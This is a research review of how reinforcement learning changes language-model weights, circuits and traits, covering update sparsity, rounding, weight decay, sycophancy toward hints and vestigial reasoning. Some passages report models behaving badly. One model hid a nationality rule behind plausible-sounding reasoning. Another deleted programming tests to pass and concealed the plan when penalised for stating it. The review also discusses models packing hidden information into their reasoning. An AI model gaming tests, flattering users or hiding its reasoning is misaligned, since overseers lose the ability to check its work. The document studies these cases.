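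Although 72% of the model's weights stayed the same, most circuits with more than a few weights probably contain some that changed. Nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. If each weight independently had a 72% chance of staying the same, a circuit of ten weights would have less than a 4% chance of containing no changed weights. Real changes cluster, so some circuits will have a higher chance than that.

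Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated training with every weight frozen except those that had changed in the full run. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the full run, and 90.5% of the two models' final weights matched. Much of that match was automatic, because the frozen weights had also ended the full run at their starting values. If the frozen weights made up 77% of the total, as in the released PRIME model, the two runs agreed on about three-fifths of the rest. The experiment shows that the task didn't need changes in the frozen weights, but it didn't test whether the restricted run preserved behaviours unrelated to the task any better than the full run.

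### What rounding hides

Most of these models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, while a typical reinforcement-learning update moves a weight by about 0.000003. Training programs therefore usually keep a second copy of the weights in FP32, a format with about seven significant digits. They apply each update to the FP32 copy and round that copy to BF16 whenever they run the model.

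*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured weight updates in GRPO runs on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its BF16 value. Smaller updates accumulate in the FP32 copy until the rounded value changes. For a weight of 0.02, this takes about 26 full-size updates in the same direction.

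*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, where each update changed about 0.6% of the BF16 weights but more than 99% of the FP32 ones. The 72% of weights that never seemed to change under PRIME therefore probably changed too, by amounts too small to show.

The original count had a further problem. It treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but BF16 values below about 0.002 lie closer together than that. Some real changes therefore counted as no change. Mukherjee and colleagues also report results for stricter tolerances, which make a big difference for some models:

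| Training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (DeepSeek-Math 7B) | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| PRIME (Eurus-2 7B) | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| PPO, another policy-gradient method (Mistral 7B) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| KTO, which uses answers labelled good or bad (Eurus 7B) | 96.0% | 71.8% |

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that in effect counts a weight as unchanged only if its BF16 value is identical before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for supervised fine-tuning. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, come from versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for a long time on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. Training only on mathematics or only on code left about half of the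 weights unchanged. Long and varied training may therefore change many weights that a short run on one subject does not.

### The three-gate explanation

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three "gates". The first limits the size of each update. On-policy training shifts probability among outputs that the policy already produces, so each update changes the policy only slightly. If the KL divergence between the policy before and after an update is at most $K$, the change in the weights satisfies approximately

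$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest sensitivity of the policy's probabilities to the weights, among the directions in which the update moves them. Cutting $K$ to a quarter halves the largest possible change. The limit doesn't require an explicit KL penalty, which fits a result from Mukherjee and colleagues: a GRPO run with the penalty left 69.8% of weights unchanged, and one without it 68.8%.

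The second gate determines where the update goes. A trained weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input much more than others, and Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to leave the most amplified directions alone. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of weights changed by any two runs overlapped by about 0.58 on average (the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either), compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They then rotated or rearranged the internal coordinates of two layers in another model without changing its outputs. After training, the overlap with a run on the unaltered model fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others.

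The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes. Its effect is hard to separate from the second gate's, because rotating a matrix also changes the sizes of its individual weights, and therefore which of them can cross the rounding threshold. Rearranging attention heads moves their weights to new positions, so a comparison by position would find less overlap even if training changed every head exactly as before. The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the starting model's layout, but not that the strong directions are the cause.

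The two studies agree that reinforcement learning changes fewer stored weights than supervised fine-tuning usually does, and that different runs tend to change the same ones, but they disagree about the cause. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the unchanged weights as receiving no gradient, and attribute this mainly to training data close to what the policy already produces. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which couldn't have happened if the gradients had been zero. Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements also rule out zero gradients as the explanation.

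Training on data close to the model's own outputs may still matter for another reason, since it can keep updates small. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Some of these figures come from public models with different training settings, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

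The second gate's contribution is also uncertain. Miahi and Belilovsky calculated from the sizes of the weights and Adam's largest possible step that rounding alone would hide 95% to 98% of single updates. Zhu and colleagues point out that the FP32 copy keeps accumulating updates, so rounding alone can't explain why particular weights still look unchanged after a whole run. The updates to those weights must also be unusually small or largely cancel out.

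### Why unchanged weights don't guarantee an unchanged function

A circuit can behave differently without any change to its own weights, because earlier layers may send it different inputs. A network's activity can also change noticeably even if most of its weights stay the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each connection between a network's components contributes to its output. Among other models, they compared DeepSeek-Math before and after GRPO, which left about 68% of its weights unchanged. On one set of mathematics problems, the average contribution was 4% to 19% higher after GRPO, depending on how much of each solution they analysed. On a second set, it fell slightly in three of four settings.

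Zhang and colleagues report that policy-gradient training generally strengthened these connections and spread activity more evenly among them, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects. This is weak evidence against the intuition that reinforcement learning removes the parts of a network it doesn't need. But they measured activity only while the models did mathematics, so they could have missed the decay of a circuit for an unrelated topic, such as cheese.

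Conversely, a circuit can keep its function even when many of its weights change. Suppose a circuit's output is the sum of 1,000 contributions of equal size, half positive and half negative at random, and training changes 200 of the weights by 0.6% each, about one BF16 step. The output typically changes by about 0.3% if the changes have random directions, and by about 4% if they all shift it the same way. There is no general reason to expect updates computed from arithmetic to all weaken a cheese preference, unless arithmetic and the preference depend on some of the same internal signals.

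### How much weight decay removes

At each update, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay setting. If nothing else affects the weight, the fraction left after $T$ updates is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}$$

| Example | Learning rate | Decay | Updates | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, if decay were 0.1 | 0.000003 | 0.1 | 400 | 99.99% |
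| DPO run by Mukherjee and colleagues | 0.0000005 (peak) | 0 | any | 100% |
| A long reinforcement-learning run | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| Training at a pretraining-like rate | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 5% |

The last two rows use illustrative values. In the long reinforcement-learning run, decay would take almost seven million updates to halve an unused weight. At the higher rate, decay could nearly eliminate an unused preference. If the cheese circuit added 4 points to the score of "cheddar" and its output shrank to 5% of its original size, it would add only 0.2 points, and the model would pick cheddar 55% of the time instead of 98%.

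That assumes the output shrinks in proportion to a single weight. If the signal passes through four layers in a row that each shrink it to 5%, only about 0.0006% of its strength remains. Normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, could offset part of this loss. In the long reinforcement-learning run, even four layers would reduce the signal by only 0.4%.

Weight decay also preserves the pattern of a circuit's weights, since it shrinks them all by the same proportion. The circuit loses its influence long before its information is lost, and amplifying its output could in principle restore the preference.

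Weight decay may have no effect in a low-precision run. With the settings for the long reinforcement-learning run, it shrinks a weight by one part in ten million per update, which is far too little for BF16 to record and close to the limit even for FP32. If a program stores weights only in BF16, rounding erases each reduction before the next one arrives, which protects an idle circuit from decay. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, cites a study of small language models in which 77% to 98% of the weights stored this way never changed during full fine-tuning.

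With an FP32 copy of the weights, updates for the rewarded task can damage an unrelated circuit more than decay does. In the long reinforcement-learning run, decay removes about 0.00002 from a weight of 0.02. If Adam moves that weight in random directions, it typically ends up about 0.0001 from where it started, five times as far. If the task keeps pushing it the same way, it could move by 0.01, half its original value. Arithmetic training could therefore overwrite weights that the cheese circuit also uses, even with decay switched off.

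### Two circuits that training removed

Gradient training can remove a circuit that works. The best-understood example is in a small network that learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the possible sums. The network first memorised those sums and got the others wrong. Much later, its accuracy on the others rose sharply, a delayed improvement called grokking.

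A circuit that does the addition with trigonometric identities began growing well before the network's accuracy on new sums jumped, while memorised answers still dominated its output. The jump came in a final "clean-up" phase, when weight decay removed the memorisation. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 1, decay alone would halve an unused weight in about 700 updates, ten thousand times faster than in the long reinforcement-learning example.

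Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general circuit replaced memorisation because it can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay favours it once it has formed. Memorisation needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, while the general circuit doesn't. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if they continued training it on few enough examples, and their experiments confirmed this. So the general circuit can also disappear, even though it answers new sums better, if training no longer favours it.

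The other example is in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on a task that they could solve either from such examples or from remembered labels. The networks first learned to use the examples, then lost this ability as training continued, although their training loss kept falling. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seemed to help the ability last, so it can favour a circuit that would otherwise lose out to another.

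*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a 2025 follow-up by Singh and colleagues, found that the networks hadn't switched to memory alone. Their final strategy used remembered labels but also depended on which labels appeared in the prompt. It competed with in-context learning but shared parts of the same circuit, and this sharing had helped in-context learning emerge. So part of a circuit can survive in a new role after the behaviour it first supported has gone. The researchers also found a version of the task in which in-context learning persisted.

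In all of these experiments, the network trained on examples labeled with correct answers, and another strategy could replace the original one on the same task. Arithmetic training doesn't teach another strategy for the cheese circuit's task, so decay and interference through shared weights are more likely to damage the circuit than replacement is.

### Comparing circuits before and after

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for a circuit before and after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either supervised fine-tuning or a variant of GRPO, and then searched for the attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that the model uses to answer chemistry questions. To find them, they replaced some heads' activity with activity from a different question, such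 as one about another molecule, and left the other heads unchanged. They looked for a small set of replacements that made the model give the other question's answer.

The original circuit had 297 heads, just over half of those in the model. The circuit found after reinforcement learning included about 68% of these 297 heads, and the one found after supervised fine-tuning about 52%. Circuits this large would overlap considerably by chance. The reinforcement-learning circuit contained 51% of all the model's heads and the supervised circuit 46%, so random sets of the same sizes would include about 51% and 46% of the original circuit. Reinforcement learning thus exceeded chance by about 17 percentage points and supervised fine-tuning by about 6. This difference still favours reinforcement learning, but a 17-point excess is much weaker evidence of preservation than "68% retained" suggests.

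The comparison has other weaknesses. According to the paper's method section, reinforcement learning started from the supervised fine-tuned model, but the plot of circuit retention shows both methods starting from the original circuit. If the method section is right, reinforcement learning may have restored heads that supervised training had displaced. The researchers also don't report repeating the search on an unchanged model, so some heads may appear to be missing because of noise in the search. Finally, the circuit is used to answer the kind of question that earned reward, so the result doesn't show what happens to an unrewarded circuit.

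The behavioural tests address that question more directly. The model trained with reinforcement learning also did better on earlier abilities, even though its output probabilities had moved further from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues found no clear relation between how much the original model depended on a head and how much that head's role changed. One would expect such a relation, at least within this circuit, if training had selectively removed the less necessary heads.

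#### When two causal tests disagree

Whether a head belongs to a circuit can depend on which effect researchers measure. *Ghost Heads Across Training* followed OLMo-3-7B through pretraining, mid-training, and reinforcement learning. The study used activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another and measures how the output changes. One version of the test measured the effect on the model's most likely answer, and the other measured the effect on all of its output probabilities.

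The two versions agreed for most components, but some attention heads, which the study calls ghost heads, scored high on the first and near zero on the second. For example, a head could raise the probability of cheddar from 49% to 51% while brie falls from 51% to 49%. This would change the model's top choice but barely alter the probabilities. A researcher who looked only at the top choice would greatly overestimate the head's importance.

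Ghost heads became more common whenever the training objective changed, then faded within each stage. During mid-training, the effects became concentrated in a few heads on which both tests agreed. Reinforcement learning did not bring the ghost heads back. It made the model more likely to get a problem right on the first attempt but no more likely to get it right at least once in 32 attempts. The study concludes that reinforcement learning shifted the whole model slightly and did not reorganise individual circuits. If so, most circuits would survive with small changes. The tests used mathematics, so they can't establish this for other behaviours.

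*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) also found that reinforcement learning worked through existing components. It examined a model whose prompts contained an empty section reserved for reasoning. Some attention heads in the original model already paid particular attention to that section. When the researchers patched single heads between the original and trained models, the heads that carried most of the change were among these. Training altered what the heads passed on, so finding the same heads before and after training wouldn't show that they still did the same thing.

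#### What "the same circuit" can mean

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, tested methods for comparing circuits. They trained two transformers of about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logic proofs. Training forced 75% of the weights to zero in one model but not in the other. After reinforcement learning on both, they extracted circuits and compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads from each. The overlap was 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

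However, many heads had tied scores, and the program had been choosing among them by their order in a list. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, even though the circuits and scores hadn't changed. This undermined the conclusion in an earlier abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the set of selected heads was stable.

Groups of connections overlapped by only 0.16 between the two models, about what the researchers expected by chance. The models had trained separately and may never have shared a circuit, so the low overlap doesn't show that reinforcement learning destroyed one. Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of about 0.8, only slightly more than the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size in the sparse model.

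To support a claim that "the same circuit" persisted, a study therefore needs to measure at least the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between repeated extractions from an unchanged model. Without these baselines, 68% overlap could mean that the circuit was preserved, that it was damaged, or that the measurement is mostly noise. Low overlap is also ambiguous, because several different sets of components can support the same behaviour in one network, and two extractions may find different sets.

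Switching off the original components in the trained model is a more direct test because it shows whether the behaviour still depends on them. Experiments with backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger) test only whether the response survived.

The sparse model's reinforcement learning had used only proofs that combined several rules, and the circuits for these proofs contained components that the single-rule circuits did not. When Sheng and Fu switched off these extra components, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. The single-rule abilities had survived training that never tested them separately, and they didn't depend on the extra components. But they were also useful for the combined proofs, so the reward may have helped to maintain them, which it would not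 have done for the cheese preference.

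## Experiments on traits that accompany reward

The single-rule abilities in Sheng and Fu's experiment may have lasted because the rewarded proofs used them. Many traits are less closely connected to reward. To learn how a weaker connection affects a trait, researchers have to know the connection's strength before training and then track the trait across updates. Soubki and colleagues did this first in a table of prompts and actions, where they could set the strength exactly, and then in two small language models.

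In the table, a hidden quality $z$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, determines how often an action earns reward. To decide which prompt-action pairs display the trait, the researchers calculated

$$m=\mu+\gamma z+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is random noise. A pair displays the trait if $m$ is above zero. The constant $\mu$ sets how common the trait is at the start, and $\gamma$ sets how closely it follows quality. All 16 actions for a prompt start out equally probable, so no action has a head start. Changing $\gamma$ altered the trait's course but left the reward curve as it was.

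Such a trait can become only so common. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and half of all pairs display the trait, a policy that picked the best of the 16 actions for every prompt would display it about 83% of the time. The other 17% of best actions lack the trait and receive no penalty for it.

### Hints that are sometimes right

The first language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options, such as (36 + 22) × 6. A line in the prompt suggested one of the options. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the right letter. Responses could have at most 16 tokens, so the model had almost no room to write out its working. Soubki and colleagues did three runs per condition. Each run had 100 updates, and each update used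 eight responses to each of 16 new questions.

They measured what they call sycophancy on 512 separate questions, each shown with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model picks a wrong option when the hint recommends it than when the hint recommends another wrong option. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Hint is right | Expected reward from copying it | Expected reward from guessing among the other three | Sycophancy after training |
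|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | Near 0 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Near 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.17 | Follows almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.08 | Follows almost every wrong hint |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.03 | Follows almost every wrong hint |

The two middle columns follow from the set-up, and they give reason to doubt that this is hitchhiking. Guessing among all four options earns an average reward of 0.25. For a model that can't do the arithmetic, copying a hint that is right half the time doubles that, so copying is a good strategy and causes the reward. It would be useless only to a model that could already work out the answers.

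By the paper's definition, sycophancy still counts as a hitchhiker because the reward function doesn't target it. A stricter definition would cover only the copying of wrong hints. Training never rewarded that behaviour, but a model that can't tell right hints from wrong ones can't copy only the right ones. The copying of wrong hints spread because the same circuit also produced the rewarded copying of right hints.

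The paper's opening example, the long tail of the male widowbird, has a similar problem. In the field study the paper cites, a researcher lengthened some males' tails by gluing on feathers, and those males had more success in mating. The tail therefore caused some of what selection acts on, although the paper presents it as a sign of fitness that does nothing for the bird's fitness.

The 25% condition is the one that tests a neutral trait, because its hints carry no information about the answer. Sycophancy stayed near zero in that condition, as it did in the runs without hints, so neutral training didn't create it. The experiment couldn't test whether neutral training preserves existing sycophancy, because the model hardly followed wrong hints to begin with.

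When the hint is correct 10% of the time, it carries information, since avoiding the suggested option raises a guesser's average reward from 0.25 to 0.30. A model that always avoided that option would score about −0.33. The measured score was near zero, which suggests that 100 updates were too few for the model to learn from so small a gain, or that it learned enough arithmetic not to need the hint.

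### Fifteen features inside a network

In the second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, to obtain 32,768 features at one middle layer. They chose 15 of these based on how strongly each correlated with correct answers before training: the five most positive (about 0.25 to 0.27), the five most negative (−0.37 to −0.40) and five controls with almost no correlation.

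Over 20 updates, the first five features generally became more active and the second five less active, while the controls ended near their starting levels. Nearly all of this change happened in the first three to five updates. Accuracy kept improving after that, from 16% in the first three training batches to 63% in the last three, so the features leveled off while the model was still learning.

The paper doesn't label the features, but its set-up suggests one explanation for the early plateau. A base model has learned only to continue text, so when prompted with a series of solved problems, it tends to answer the question and then invent another. The checking program read the last answer in the text, so a rollout that continued past a correct solution could lose the reward. Learning to stop would quickly increase reward. Features that respond to the extra text would become less active as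 that text disappeared, then level off once it was gone. If so, the correlation was real but came from the model's failure to stop, which a few updates fixed.

In these runs, Soubki and colleagues had frozen the layers up to the point of measurement. They then repeated the experiment with every layer trainable. Over the first three updates, texts that activate feature 27505, one of the positively correlated features, became more common, which alone would have raised its average activity by about 0.10. But the network's response to the same texts weakened by about 0.15, so the average fell. This happened in all three runs, and fresh samples confirmed both changes.

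Training can therefore favour text that goes with a feature while weakening the feature itself. The change in response to fixed text was on average 55% as large as the total change across the five positively correlated features, and 2% as large across the five negatively correlated ones. The weakening could reflect a shift in how the network represents the feature rather than the decay of a circuit.

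The five controls, which had zero correlation before training, also changed a little. In the first of the three runs, texts that activate each of them became slightly rarer over the first three updates. Four of the controls lost less than 0.06 this way, compared with 0.39 to 0.83 for the negatively correlated features.

### Reasoning that the model may no longer need

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argues that training often leaves in reasoning that doesn't help. Passages of reasoning can become common because they once accompanied high reward, then remain after the model has learned to do without them, like vestigial organs.

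His main example comes from *Do models say what they learn*, in which Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge loan applications. A hidden rule rewarded the model for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans. The model learned the rule within about 150 updates, and its decisions then matched it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. Two applicants differed only in nationality, and each spent about $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model dismissed the deficit as minor for the Canadian and called it a serious risk for the American.

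Biddulph predicted that the trained model would decide much the same way without any reasoning. Andy Arditi tested this by forcing the model to begin its response with the recommendation. Agreement with the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original instructions, and to 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the model can reach its decision internally most of the time, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

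That reading is somewhat generous, because guessing would give 50% agreement if the two nationalities were equally common. A model that applied the rule in 47% of cases and guessed in the rest would reach 73.6% agreement, and one that applied it in 63% of cases would reach 81.3%. The forced answers show that the network can apply the rule directly, but less reliably than with its usual reasoning.

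An earlier test by Arditi and colleagues also suggests that the reasoning isn't useless. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, swapped the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning and asked for the recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the reasoning rather than the nationality in the prompt. The share fell to 75% when they let the model add to the kept reasoning, and to 37% when they deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model write a new one.

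The two tests are compatible if the network has two routes to the decision. Nationality can affect the recommendation directly, or it can influence the written reasoning, which then determines the recommendation. The written reasoning is partly redundant but still strongly influences the recommendation when it's available. A commenter on the loan study expected this influence to disappear with longer or more varied training, because the word "Canadian" is a more reliable cue than reasoning that may contain errors. But the model was already wrong in only 0.5% of cases, so relying on the direct route could improve accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

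There was also a simpler reason for the reasoning to last, which is that one of the reward functions covered format, including the markers around the reasoning and the recommendation. A response without a reasoning section would have lost that reward, so the study can't show whether training on correctness alone would have removed the reasoning.

#### Which attributes the model came to mention

Arditi and colleagues also tried other hidden rules, based on attributes such as education, occupation or net income. For each rule, they calculated how strongly the untrained model's explicit use of the attribute correlated with a correct decision. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative.

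An untrained model that mentions net income usually argues that a surplus is good and a deficit bad. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a surplus, rollouts that make this argument are right more often than the others, and training reinforces the argument along with the decision. If the rule is to approve applicants with a deficit, the same argument leads to wrong decisions. Rollouts that ignore net income, play it down or focus on a master's degree are then right more often, so training reinforces those, although none of them states the rule.

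The changes were modest compared with the change in the decisions themselves. Biddulph's account explains this too. Once the network can apply the rule without writing it down, responses that mention the rule are as likely to be right as those that don't, so mentioning it no longer affects reward. He describes explicit and implicit reasoning as racing each other, and the mixture of the two stops changing when training converges. The data are rough, however, because a second language model classified whether each response used the attribute. It could detect that a response treated net income as important, but not that the model reasoned about net income inconsistently from case to case.

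Before training, the model hardly ever gave nationality as a reason for its decisions, so there were few if any such rollouts to reinforce, even though an explicit rule about nationality would have led to correct decisions.

Biddulph applies the same reasoning to an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When trained only on the outcome, the model briefly said it would delete the tests, then deleted them. When training also penalised it for stating such plans, it wrote a long attempt at a real solution, ended with a vague phrase, and then deleted the tests. He suspects that the long attempt was left over from when the model did try to solve the problems. In his explanation, the penalty removed the short, open plan, but nothing favoured shortening the rest. He calls these explanations speculative and suggests checking them against the model's reasoning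 at successive stages of training.

#### Would a length penalty remove it?

One commenter doubted that useless reasoning would survive if developers rewarded only outcomes, tested the model on the kind of input it had trained on and penalised length aggressively. The commenter pointed out that some models reason at great length because their developers never penalised them for it. Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably solve the problem, and he expected it to eliminate the reasoning altogether in the loan task.

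He still advises against penalizing length, because a penalty gives the model an incentive to pack hidden information into fewer words, which would make the text harder for people to check. He also argues that even unreliable reasoning offers some evidence of what the model used to consider. The two sides disagree about whether the penalty is desirable, but they agree that useless reasoning can persist until it is penalized, after which it is unlikely to last.

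*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) trained models on ReasoningGym puzzles and measured how much cutting the reasoning short changed the answer. On some tasks the answer hardly changed, even after training. Reasoning tended to matter more after training on tasks where it had mattered more before, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The starting model's reliance on reasoning therefore accounted for some of the variation between tasks after training, but left most of it unexplained.

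### Rewards assigned at random

If rewards are assigned at random, every trait is reward-neutral, so the average update should be zero and only drift should remain. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a result that seemed to contradict this. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

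The proposed cause was clipping, which stops further pushes on a token once its probability has changed by more than, say, 20% since sampling. A token that started at 10% gets no upward push beyond 12%. For a token that started at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops its upward pushes but does stop downward ones at 72%. Pushes that would otherwise cancel may then favour what the model already does most often. According to Shao and colleagues, the Qwen model's most frequent behaviours included a style of reasoning that resembles computer code, and the model did better when it used that style.

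Other researchers soon disputed nearly all of this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checkers, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. Qwen may also have already seen the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark Qwen had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan et al., 2026) attributes Qwen's original gains to shortcuts to memorised answers.

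Chandak, Goel and Prabhu instead questioned the accuracies that papers reported for models before training. They compared several papers' figures with official or standardised results and found discrepancies, including one in *Spurious Rewards*. If a paper understates the original model's accuracy, part of the apparent gain is accuracy that a better prompt would have produced without training.

Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. According to the review's summary, they found the bias from clipping too small to provide a useful signal, and they observed gains in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model, because a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

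#### The same rollouts, two different models

The most informative recent experiments are in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation. They took two saved copies of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun to train on more carefully chosen data. Each copy generated a set of rollouts. The researchers then trained both copies on both sets with identical random rewards, using 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination.

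| Rollouts from | Copy trained | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier copy | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later copy | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later copy | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

Both copies received the same texts and rewards, so the quality of the rollouts can't explain the difference between the copies. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy had abilities it wasn't yet using and that training without any information about correctness could bring them out.

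The spread between runs matters as much as the averages, because an average improvement is not enough to show that random rewards push in any particular direction. In the second row, the 16 gains add up to about 72 points, and a single run accounts for 66.5 of them. The other fifteen gained less than half a point each on average, which looks like drift with one lucky run. The gains in the fourth row were more evenly distributed, but drift could produce a positive average there too, because accuracy that starts at 13.5% has much more room to rise than to fall. Suppose chance raises the log-odds of a right answer by 2 in half of the runs and lowers them by 2 in the other half. Accuracy that starts at 13.5% becomes 54% or 2%, an average gain of 14 points. From a start of 2.5%, the same changes give an average gain of about 6 points.

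Accuracy here sometimes moved by tens of percentage points in 500 updates, while drift in the one-parameter model typically moved a trait by about half a point over ten thousand. A neutral trait in a real network can evidently drift much further than in the one-parameter model if many weights affect it and the starting policy is close to one that works differently.

In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the instruction was also random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% at every measurement. Updates from random rewards therefore hardly affected the model's arithmetic unless the prompt asked for mathematics. This suggests that the cheese preference, which no arithmetic question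 activates, would survive training, although 500 updates is a short run.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the explanation as an open question, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The studies agree that the starting model's tendencies can determine the outcome when the reward carries little information. For a trait unrelated to reward, "neutral" describes the average over many runs, but a developer usually has only one run.

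### What shared weights carry between prompts

Wrong rewards have a different effect when they match mistakes the model already makes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model entirely on incorrect labels taken from model-generated answers. The model earned 149% more reward on these labels than on correct ones, and its outputs became less varied. Training reinforced its existing errors because the checker now accepted them.

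Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, asked how far such an error spreads when a checker accepts it on only some prompts. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 weights on 64 single-digit multiplications. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate each one's probability exactly. For every multiplication, the checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer. In some runs each multiplication had its own wrong answer, and in others 4, 16 or all 64 multiplications shared the same one. The checker's error rate was the same in every run.

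The mechanism follows from the advantages. Let $V$ be the policy's average reward and $u$ the fraction of prompts on which the checker accepts a given wrong answer. Where it accepts the answer, the advantage is $1-V$, and where it rejects it, $-V$. If the policy gives that answer equally often on every prompt and the prompts share weights evenly, the combined push is proportional to

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

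An error that the checker accepts on 60% of prompts therefore spreads while the policy's average reward is 0.44 and declines once that average exceeds 0.60. If the checker accepts an error on only one prompt in 64, training on the other 63 works against it almost from the start. These effects require the prompts to share weights, since otherwise a rejection on one prompt would not affect another.

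The results roughly fit this. Before training, the designated wrong answer made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, it made up 2.5% if it worked on only one prompt and 16% if it worked on all of them. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. Li and colleagues then gave each prompt its own copy of the network, all starting from the same weights. Whether the wrong answer worked on one prompt or all of them then made almost no difference, which is good causal evidence that the effect depended on shared weights.

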